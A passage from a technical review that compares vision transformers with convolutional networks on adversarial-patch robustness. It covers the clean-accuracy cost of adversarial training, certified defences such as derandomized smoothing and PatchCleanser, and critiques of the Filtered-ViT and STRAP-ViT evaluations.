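However, this measure is a little unfair to DeiT-tiny, which classifies more clean images correctly than ResNet-18. The extra images are probably harder to classify and easier to attack. Suppose that DeiT-tiny gets right every clean image that ResNet-18 does, and that the patch makes it misclassify all of the extra ones. On the shared images, DeiT-tiny would then still get 22.48/60.13, or 37.4%, right under attack, and ResNet-18's lead would shrink to 1.7 points, again within sampling error. With two tokens, the same correction leaves DeiT-tiny at 10.4% and ResNet-18 at 19.3%. ResNet-18's two-token lead therefore holds whichever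 measure is used, but the one-token result depends on the measure.

### Does the ViT's smaller loss recur?

Bai and colleagues' DeiT-small and ResNet-50 are the closest larger match to DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18. Their drops in clean accuracy were nearly equal, at 10.2 points for DeiT-small and 9.5 for ResNet-50. Both started from almost the same clean accuracy, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons.

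Among the small networks from Singh and colleagues, ViT-S lost about two points more clean accuracy than ConvNeXt-T with the standard stem, but about one and a half points less with the convolutional stem. The standard error of such a difference is roughly 1.2 points if the samples are independent, so neither result is conclusive.

The four medium and large networks with the convolutional stem had between 81.6% and 82.6% clean accuracy after normal training. After adversarial training, the medium ViT had 72.4% and the medium ConvNeXt had 74.1%. The ConvNeXt lost less, because it finished 1.7 points higher and had started at most one point higher. The large ViT finished at 76.3% and the large ConvNeXt at 75.9%, which is too close to say which lost more.

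None of these pairs shows a twofold difference like the one between ResNet-18 and DeiT-tiny. A ViT can lose less clean accuracy than a CNN, but the results for the larger models give no reason to expect that it will.

### Starting weights, augmentation and training length

Singh and colleagues changed the training recipe one step at a time, which separates its effects from those of the architecture. The table shows clean accuracy after ℓ∞ training, and each row adds a change to the recipe in the row above.

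| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem | ViT-S, conv. stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 64.0 | 61.5 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Normally trained starting weights | 69.4 | 66.8 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Heavy augmentation | 71.0 | 65.2 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| 300 epochs | 72.4 | 69.2 | 72.7 | 72.5 |

Starting weights affect clean accuracy the most. Beginning from a normally trained network added 4.9 to 8.4 points, although some of that gain may come from more total training. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k instead added at most 0.6 points, so a good starting network seems to help more than extra data.

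Heavy augmentation helps one ConvNeXt and slightly hurts both ViTs, which then recover with longer training. A 50-epoch comparison with heavy augmentation would therefore understate what the ViTs can achieve. The ranking can also depend on the starting weights. With the convolutional stem, ViT-S trails ConvNeXt-T by 1.4 points when training starts from random weights but leads by 2.1 points when it starts from normally trained weights.

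The training recipe changes each network's clean accuracy by 8 to 10 points in total, more than the six-point gap between ResNet-18's loss and DeiT-tiny's. ResNet-50 varies even more, with clean accuracy at ε = 4/255 ranging from 55.5% in Wong and colleagues' fast training to 68.9% in the 100-epoch version by Croce and Hein, who also replaced ReLU with GELU. ResNet-18's large loss may well come from a recipe that suited it badly.

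Architecture still affects how much clean accuracy a model loses, but self-attention isn't necessarily the reason. Croce and Hein changed ResNet-50 step by step into ConvNeXt-T, training each version normally and then adversarially. These CNNs lost between 5.0 and 10.8 points of clean accuracy, nearly the same range as from DeiT-tiny to ResNet-18.

Two of the changes are features that DeiT also has: a stem that cuts the image into separate squares, and GELU in place of ReLU. The six versions without both features lost 10.2 points on average, while the eight with both for which before-and-after figures exist lost 7.3. Each figure is based on only 1,000 images, and the eight also differ in other ways, so the three-point difference is a rough estimate. If it holds for smaller networks, these two features, rather than self-attention, could explain about half of DeiT-tiny's advantage.

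An experiment to isolate the effect of architecture would use the same starting procedure for DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18, try several augmentation settings and training lengths on each, and compare the best results. It should also run each recipe with ε = 0. Any accuracy lost in that run would be due to the recipe, and only the remaining loss would be due to robustness.

### Does patch training avoid the loss?

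Rao and colleagues claim that patch training, unlike ℓ∞ training, doesn't reduce clean accuracy. Their results on the full test sets support this for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.3% |
| Random noise, random position | 90.9% | 98.0% |
| Optimised, fixed corner | 89.9% | 97.9% |
| Optimised, random position | 90.9% | 97.9% |
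| Optimised, moving in one random direction | 91.3% | 97.6% |
| Optimised, moving in the best of four directions | 91.2% | 97.3% |

The largest drop in clean accuracy is 0.4 points, and most versions improve slightly. Patches of random noise produce similar improvements, so the gains probably come from learning to handle partly covered images and have little to do with the attack.

Rao and colleagues protected clean accuracy by leaving half of every batch clean and keeping patches off the central 10×10 pixels. They found the limit on patch location necessary, because accuracy dropped significantly when patches could cover the centre. Including clean images can't be the whole explanation, since they note that ℓ∞ training still lowers accuracy when half the images are clean.

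Face-recognition results give some indirect evidence that training against patches lowers clean accuracy less than training against ℓ∞ attacks. When Wu and colleagues trained networks against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, clean accuracy fell by about 20 points, to below 70%. A network they trained on rectangles instead kept 98.7% accuracy with a universal patch covering 5% of the image, and it presumably did about as well on clean faces. But the task was to tell ten people apart, and with so few classes a network can ignore part of the image and still classify it correctly.

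The patch-training studies described earlier support the claim that patch training leaves clean accuracy intact well, but only for small CNNs on small images. None of them tested it by training a classifier on the full ImageNet, where fine details often separate similar classes and where ℓ∞ training reduced clean accuracy.

### Why the two kinds of training cost different amounts

One explanation is that ℓ∞ robustness forces a network to give up useful information. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* with a two-class problem that has one strong feature and many weak ones, a setup that Tramèr and Boneh later adapted. In an example with invented numbers, the strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time, while each of 900 weak features has standard deviation 1 and a mean only 0.1 in the direction of the correct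 class.

The sum of the weak features has mean 90 and standard deviation 30, and it indicates the correct class 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 moves the mean to −90, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is safe from this attack, but its accuracy on clean examples is 95%, nearly five points lower.

A patch attacker can change a few features a lot but leaves the rest alone. If the attacker overwrites nine of the 900 weak features and the classifier caps each feature at ±3, the mean falls only from 90 to about 62, and accuracy is still 98%. The best defence against patches is to keep using many features and limit the influence of each, which barely lowers accuracy on clean images.

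The effect of ε fits this account, since a larger ε makes more features unsafe to use. When Singh and colleagues took networks trained at ε = 4/255 and fine-tuned them at 8/255, ViT-S with the convolutional stem lost another 5.1 points of clean accuracy and ConvNeXt-T lost 4.1. Training against a stronger attack at the same ε can also lower clean accuracy. Replacing two steps of PGD with two steps of a better-tuned version raised ConvNeXt-T's ℓ∞ accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.8.

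DeiT-tiny fits this explanation less well. Its clean accuracy fell by 4.6 points at ε = 2/255 and by only 1.1 more at 4/255. If lost information were the main cause, the second drop would probably have been larger. A change in training recipe between the official weights and the adversarial training would explain the pattern better, because it would lower accuracy by the same amount at any ε.

Another explanation is that ℓ∞ training is a harder learning problem, and networks lose accuracy because they haven't learned it fully. Better starting weights raised both clean and ℓ∞ accuracy in all of Singh and colleagues' small networks, so not every gain in robustness has to reduce clean accuracy, and some of the usual loss is avoidable. But even their best large networks remained at least five points below their normally trained versions in clean accuracy, and more training may not recover the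 rest. Size alone doesn't explain the direct comparison either, since DeiT-tiny lost less accuracy than ResNet-18 despite having fewer parameters.

As a third explanation, Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images lie far enough from clean ones that learning to classify them doesn't affect how the network handles clean images. Changing every value in one of their 8×8 patches by 0.5 gives an ℓ2 norm of 6.9, while an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 on the same 32×32 image has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.7. A network can learn to recognise a patch and treat the image differently, but an ℓ∞-attacked image looks almost the same as the original.

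Distance from clean images can't be enough on its own to preserve accuracy, because patches over the centre are just as far away and did reduce it. Those patches can hide the object, and the network then has to guess a label from the background. Patch training should therefore reduce clean accuracy only slightly as long as the patches leave enough of the object visible. A 16×16 patch covers only 0.5% of an ImageNet image, compared with 6.25% for the patches used on CIFAR-10, so there is some reason to expect a small loss on ImageNet too.

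## Certified defences and the order of the architectures

In tests with patch attacks, normally trained CNNs were usually more robust than ViTs, but after ℓ∞ training the order varied with the networks and the number of tokens attacked. A certified defence provides a different kind of evidence, a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer on a given image. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) applied one such defence to ViTs and ResNets, and the ViTs did better at every model size. The CNNs' usual advantage can therefore disappear when the networks are used in a different way.

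### Voting over image strips

Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced the defence, called derandomized smoothing, in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. The method makes many copies of an image, blanks out everything in each copy except one vertical strip, and has the network classify each copy. The class with the most votes wins. The vote count is exact because it covers every possible strip, whereas earlier smoothing methods estimated the vote from random samples.

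In an image w pixels wide, a strip can start at any of w columns, wrapping around at the edge. If the strips are b pixels wide and the patch is m pixels wide, the patch touches at most

$$\Delta = m + b - 1$$

of them. The other strips contain no attacked pixels, so their votes can't change. At worst, each touched strip takes a vote from the leading class and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for class c, the answer is therefore certain to stay c whenever

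$$n_c > \max_{c'\ne c} n_{c'} + 2\Delta$$

For example, a 32×32 patch covers 2% of a 224×224 image. If the strips are 19 pixels wide, the patch touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 224 strips, so the leading class needs a margin of more than 100 votes. If 150 strips vote "dog", 40 vote "cat" and 34 vote for other classes, the margin is 110, and "dog" still wins by 100 to 90 even if the attacker turns 50 "dog" votes into "cat" votes. With 140 votes for "dog" and 45 for "cat", the same attack could make "cat" win by 95 to 90, so the defence can't certify the image.

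Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defence both classifies correctly and certifies. It can be computed without running an attack, and it covers attacks not yet invented, but only within the stated threat, which here is a single square patch of limited size. Levine and Feizi also tried an ℓ∞ attack on their smoothed CIFAR-10 network and found the network somewhat less robust than an undefended one.

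Strips work better than scattered pixels because the attacked pixels are all together. A copy that keeps a strip usually misses the patch, while a copy that keeps scattered pixels may include some of it. On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, strips four pixels wide reached 57.6% certified accuracy, compared with 13.3% for an older method that kept 25 scattered pixels.

### Smoothed ViTs and smoothed ResNets

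Salman and colleagues kept the voting procedure fixed and changed only the network. They paired three ViTs with ResNets of similar or larger size and fine-tuned all six for 30 epochs on ImageNet images that showed a single 19-pixel strip. The table gives accuracy in percent and the time in seconds to classify 1,024 images.

| Network | Clean, normal | Clean, smoothed | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Time |
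|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.3 | 22.9 | 19.9 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 50.6 | 24.1 | 19.8 | 16.9 | 39.8 |
| ViT-S | 79.7 | 63.5 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 149.5 |
| ViT-B | 81.7 | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| WideResNet-101-2 | 78.9 | 61.4 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 24.1 | 694.5 |

The ViT leads in every pair and at every patch size. Against a 2% patch, its lead is 3.1 points in the smallest pair, 13.3 in the middle one and 10.2 in the largest. The ViT also leads in all three pairs on CIFAR-10, by 4.3 to 5.6 points against 4×4 patches.

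Smoothing lowers clean accuracy by 12 to 25 points, but in the two larger pairs the ViT loses less. ViT-S loses 16 points and ResNet-50 loses 25, while ViT-B loses 12 and WideResNet-101-2 loses 17. In the smallest pair, both networks lose between 19 and 20 points. ViT-B can avoid part of its loss by voting on 37-pixel strips after training on 19-pixel ones. Its clean accuracy then rises to 73.2%, three points below a normal ResNet-50, and its certified accuracy against a 2% patch is still 38.2%.

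The 13-point lead in the middle pair overstates the effect of architecture, because ResNet-50 performs poorly with 19-pixel strips. At that width, it certifies fewer images than the smaller ResNet-18. When Salman and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50 on 37-pixel strips, its certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27%. ViT-S gained at most 1.3 points from a different width, so its lead over ResNet-50 shrank to about six points.

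They report this test only for the middle pair, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. If ResNet-18 gained half as much from wider strips as ResNet-50 did, and ViT-T gained as little as ViT-S did, the two smallest models would be about equal.

The starting weights also differed. The ViTs started from DeiT weights, which were trained with CutMix, and the ResNets from the official TorchVision weights. A network trained on CutMix's pasted images has already practised recognising objects from incomplete views. The comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining six-point gap would remain if the ResNet had the same pretraining. Salman and colleagues otherwise treated the ResNets fairly. They stopped the ResNets' training early to avoid overfitting, which raised ResNet-50's certified accuracy by nearly ten points over the previously published result.

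### Why blank regions suit a ViT

A 19-pixel strip overlaps two or three of the 14 columns of tokens, so at least 154 of a ViT's 196 tokens are completely blank. The smoothed ViT adds position information to all the tokens, then drops the blank ones before the first self-attention layer. This works because self-attention accepts any number of tokens, and each remaining token still carries its position. With 28 tokens left, the layers that process tokens one at a time need a seventh of the computation, and self-attention, which compares every pair, needs a forty-ninth.

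A ResNet has to slide its filters over the blank area as well, so with smoothing, ViT-S is almost 11 times faster than ResNet-50, and ViT-B is 22 times faster than WideResNet-101-2. Smoothed ViT-S still takes about 20 times as long as a ResNet-50 without smoothing, which needs 0.67 seconds for the same images. Using only every tenth strip cuts ViT-B's time from 31.5 to 3.2 seconds. This lowers its certified accuracy by only 1.4 points against a 2% patch, but from 43.8% to 36.9% against a 1% patch.

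Dropping tokens makes the ViT faster but hardly changes its accuracy, so it doesn't explain the ViT's accuracy lead. Salman and colleagues suggest that the lead comes from the global reach of self-attention, which lets a ViT focus on the visible strip at once, while a CNN also has to process the blank pixels around it. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that DeiT-small copes better than ResNet-50 when natural noise and blur damage half of its tokens.

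The same global reach makes it easy for an optimised patch to capture attention in an ordinary ViT. This weakness doesn't count against the ViT under smoothing, because the certificate treats the vote from every strip the patch touches as lost, for either architecture, whether or not the patch would have fooled the network. The comparison therefore depends on how well each network classifies clean strips, which the ViT does better. Smoothing avoids attention capture by keeping the patch out of most votes, whereas Smoothed Attention tries to weaken capture inside the network.

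*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certifies images while hiding much less of them. It covers part of the image with a mask and repeats this at enough positions that at least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If the predictions disagree, a second round of masks identifies which one to trust. Xiang and colleagues prove that the final answer is correct under any patch of the stated size if the network classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks.

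If PatchCleanser uses six mask positions along each axis, it needs 64×64-pixel masks to cover a 32×32 patch. Two of these masks leave at least 84% of the image visible, while smoothing with a 19-pixel strip leaves 8.5% visible. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reaches 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a 2% patch. Its certified accuracy is 24 points higher than the smoothed ViT-B's. This difference is larger than any between a smoothed ViT and its paired ResNet, although the two defences also use different underlying networks.

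PatchCleanser works with ResNets, ViTs and other classifiers. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) points out that the way to improve its certified accuracy is to keep the network accurate on images with two masks. This certificate also does not depend on how the network responds to the patch itself. A ViT could therefore lead under either defence and still be the weaker network when it sees the whole attacked image.

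### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

For one model and one patch size, three quantities always come in the same order:

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the worst possible patch ≤ accuracy under any particular attack.

A defender wants to know a model's true robust accuracy, which lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, but this usually cannot be computed. Certified accuracy may be too low because a certificate can miss images that are in fact safe, and accuracy under attack may be too high because an attack can miss patches that would have worked. Ranking certified figures and attack results together therefore puts certified defences at a disadvantage.

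*STRAP-ViT* compares its own accuracy under a particular attack, 78.8%, with the certified accuracies of earlier defences: 39% for a smoothed ViT-B, 62.1% for PatchCleanser and 41.7% for the defence in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (Chen et al., 2022). It concludes that STRAP-ViT outperforms the others. But the smoothed ViT-B's accuracy under the worst patch lies between 39% and its clean accuracy of about 71%, while STRAP-ViT's could be anywhere from 0% to 78.8%. The first range lies within the second, so these figures don't show which is more robust. The patch sizes also differ.

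Comparing certified and empirical accuracy can be just as misleading when the figures are nearly equal. Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of ImageNet images against 42×42 patches, and note that a strong attack had reduced the accuracy of an earlier, uncertified defence to 14%. Only the 14% could fall further under a better attack, because the certificates cover every possible patch of that size.

Comparing one model's certified accuracy with another's accuracy under attack is conclusive only when the certified figure is higher. The ℓ∞-trained DeiT-small had 21.4% accuracy under Croce and Hein's 16×16 patch attack. The smoothed ViT-S has 31.6% certified accuracy against patches four times that area, and the guarantee includes every smaller patch, so apart from sampling error it must be more robust to a single 16×16 patch than the DeiT-small. Its clean accuracy is only about three points lower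 than the DeiT-small's. By the same reasoning, the smoothed ResNet-50, with 22.8% certified accuracy against a patch covering 1% of the image, is more robust to a 16×16 patch than the ordinary ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50s that Croce and Hein attacked, which had 14.5% to 16.3% accuracy.

Under the same defence, the smoothed ViT-S has a stronger certified guarantee than the smoothed ResNet-50, but it would not necessarily do better under a real attack. Its worst-case accuracy is between 31.6% and 63.5%, and the ResNet-50's is between 18.3% and 51.5%. These ranges overlap, and Salman and colleagues report no attacks on their smoothed networks that would narrow them.

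### Filtered-ViT and STRAP-ViT

Two recent papers on defences add little to the comparison between ViTs and CNNs. Neither reports an adversarially trained baseline, so they also don't show whether the defences beat adversarial training.

Filtered-ViT, by Khanal and colleagues, filters the image and then applies strip or block smoothing with a ViT. Its experiments include a CNN, a smoothed ResNet-50 without the filter. The table gives the reported robust accuracy, in percent, against patches that each cover 1% of the image.

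| Defence | One patch | Four patches |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered-ViT | 53.2 | 46.3 |
| Smoothed ViT | 43.8 | 31.2 |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 18.3 |

The smoothed ViT leads the smoothed ResNet-50 by about 13 points in both cases, in line with Salman and colleagues' results. The experiment has no filtered ResNet-50, so it can't show whether the filter helps one architecture more than the other.

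The test is also weak. The patches come from LaVAN, an established attack that optimises visible noise in a small region, and they always sit in the corners of the image. If the smoothing uses vertical strips, placing patches in the corners weakens the attack, because patches above one another touch the same strips. With 19-pixel strips that wrap around the edge, four patches of 23×23 pixels touch 64 of the 224 strips when placed in the corners, but would touch 164 if spread evenly across the width. Khanal and colleagues also report no adaptive attack, which would use knowledge of the defence to try to get a patch past the filter.

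It is unclear what their robust accuracy measures. The formula requires the correct class to win by the 2Δ margin of a certificate, but the filter undermines the proof behind that margin because it mixes each pixel with neighbours up to three pixels away. A patch can therefore affect a region six pixels wider than itself, which the formula does not account for. It is safest to read the figures as results against one fixed attack.

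*STRAP-ViT* tests only ViTs, a ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 model, so it doesn't show how ViTs rank against convolutional networks. The defence selects tokens with unusually distributed values and alters them with randomly chosen transformations. Under a 40×40 version of Brown and colleagues' universal patch, it raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy from 3.6% to 78.8%, close to the clean accuracy of 80.5%.

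Unlike Filtered-ViT, it was tested against an adaptive attack. The attacker optimised patches to look statistically ordinary and to survive the transformations, and these patches lowered accuracy by up to 15% from the clean baseline. If that means percentage points, the drop was about nine times as large as the one caused by the ordinary patch. The paper reports this result briefly, without a table, the patch size or the number of optimisation steps, so it is hard to judge how strong the attack was.

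The other results also need checking. In every column, the figures for attacks with two, three and four patches are identical to those for a different attack that uses one patch at three sizes. One top-5 accuracy (the share of images with the correct class among the five most likely) is 100.3%. At least some of these numbers must be wrong, so the multi-patch results are unreliable even as evidence about ViTs alone.
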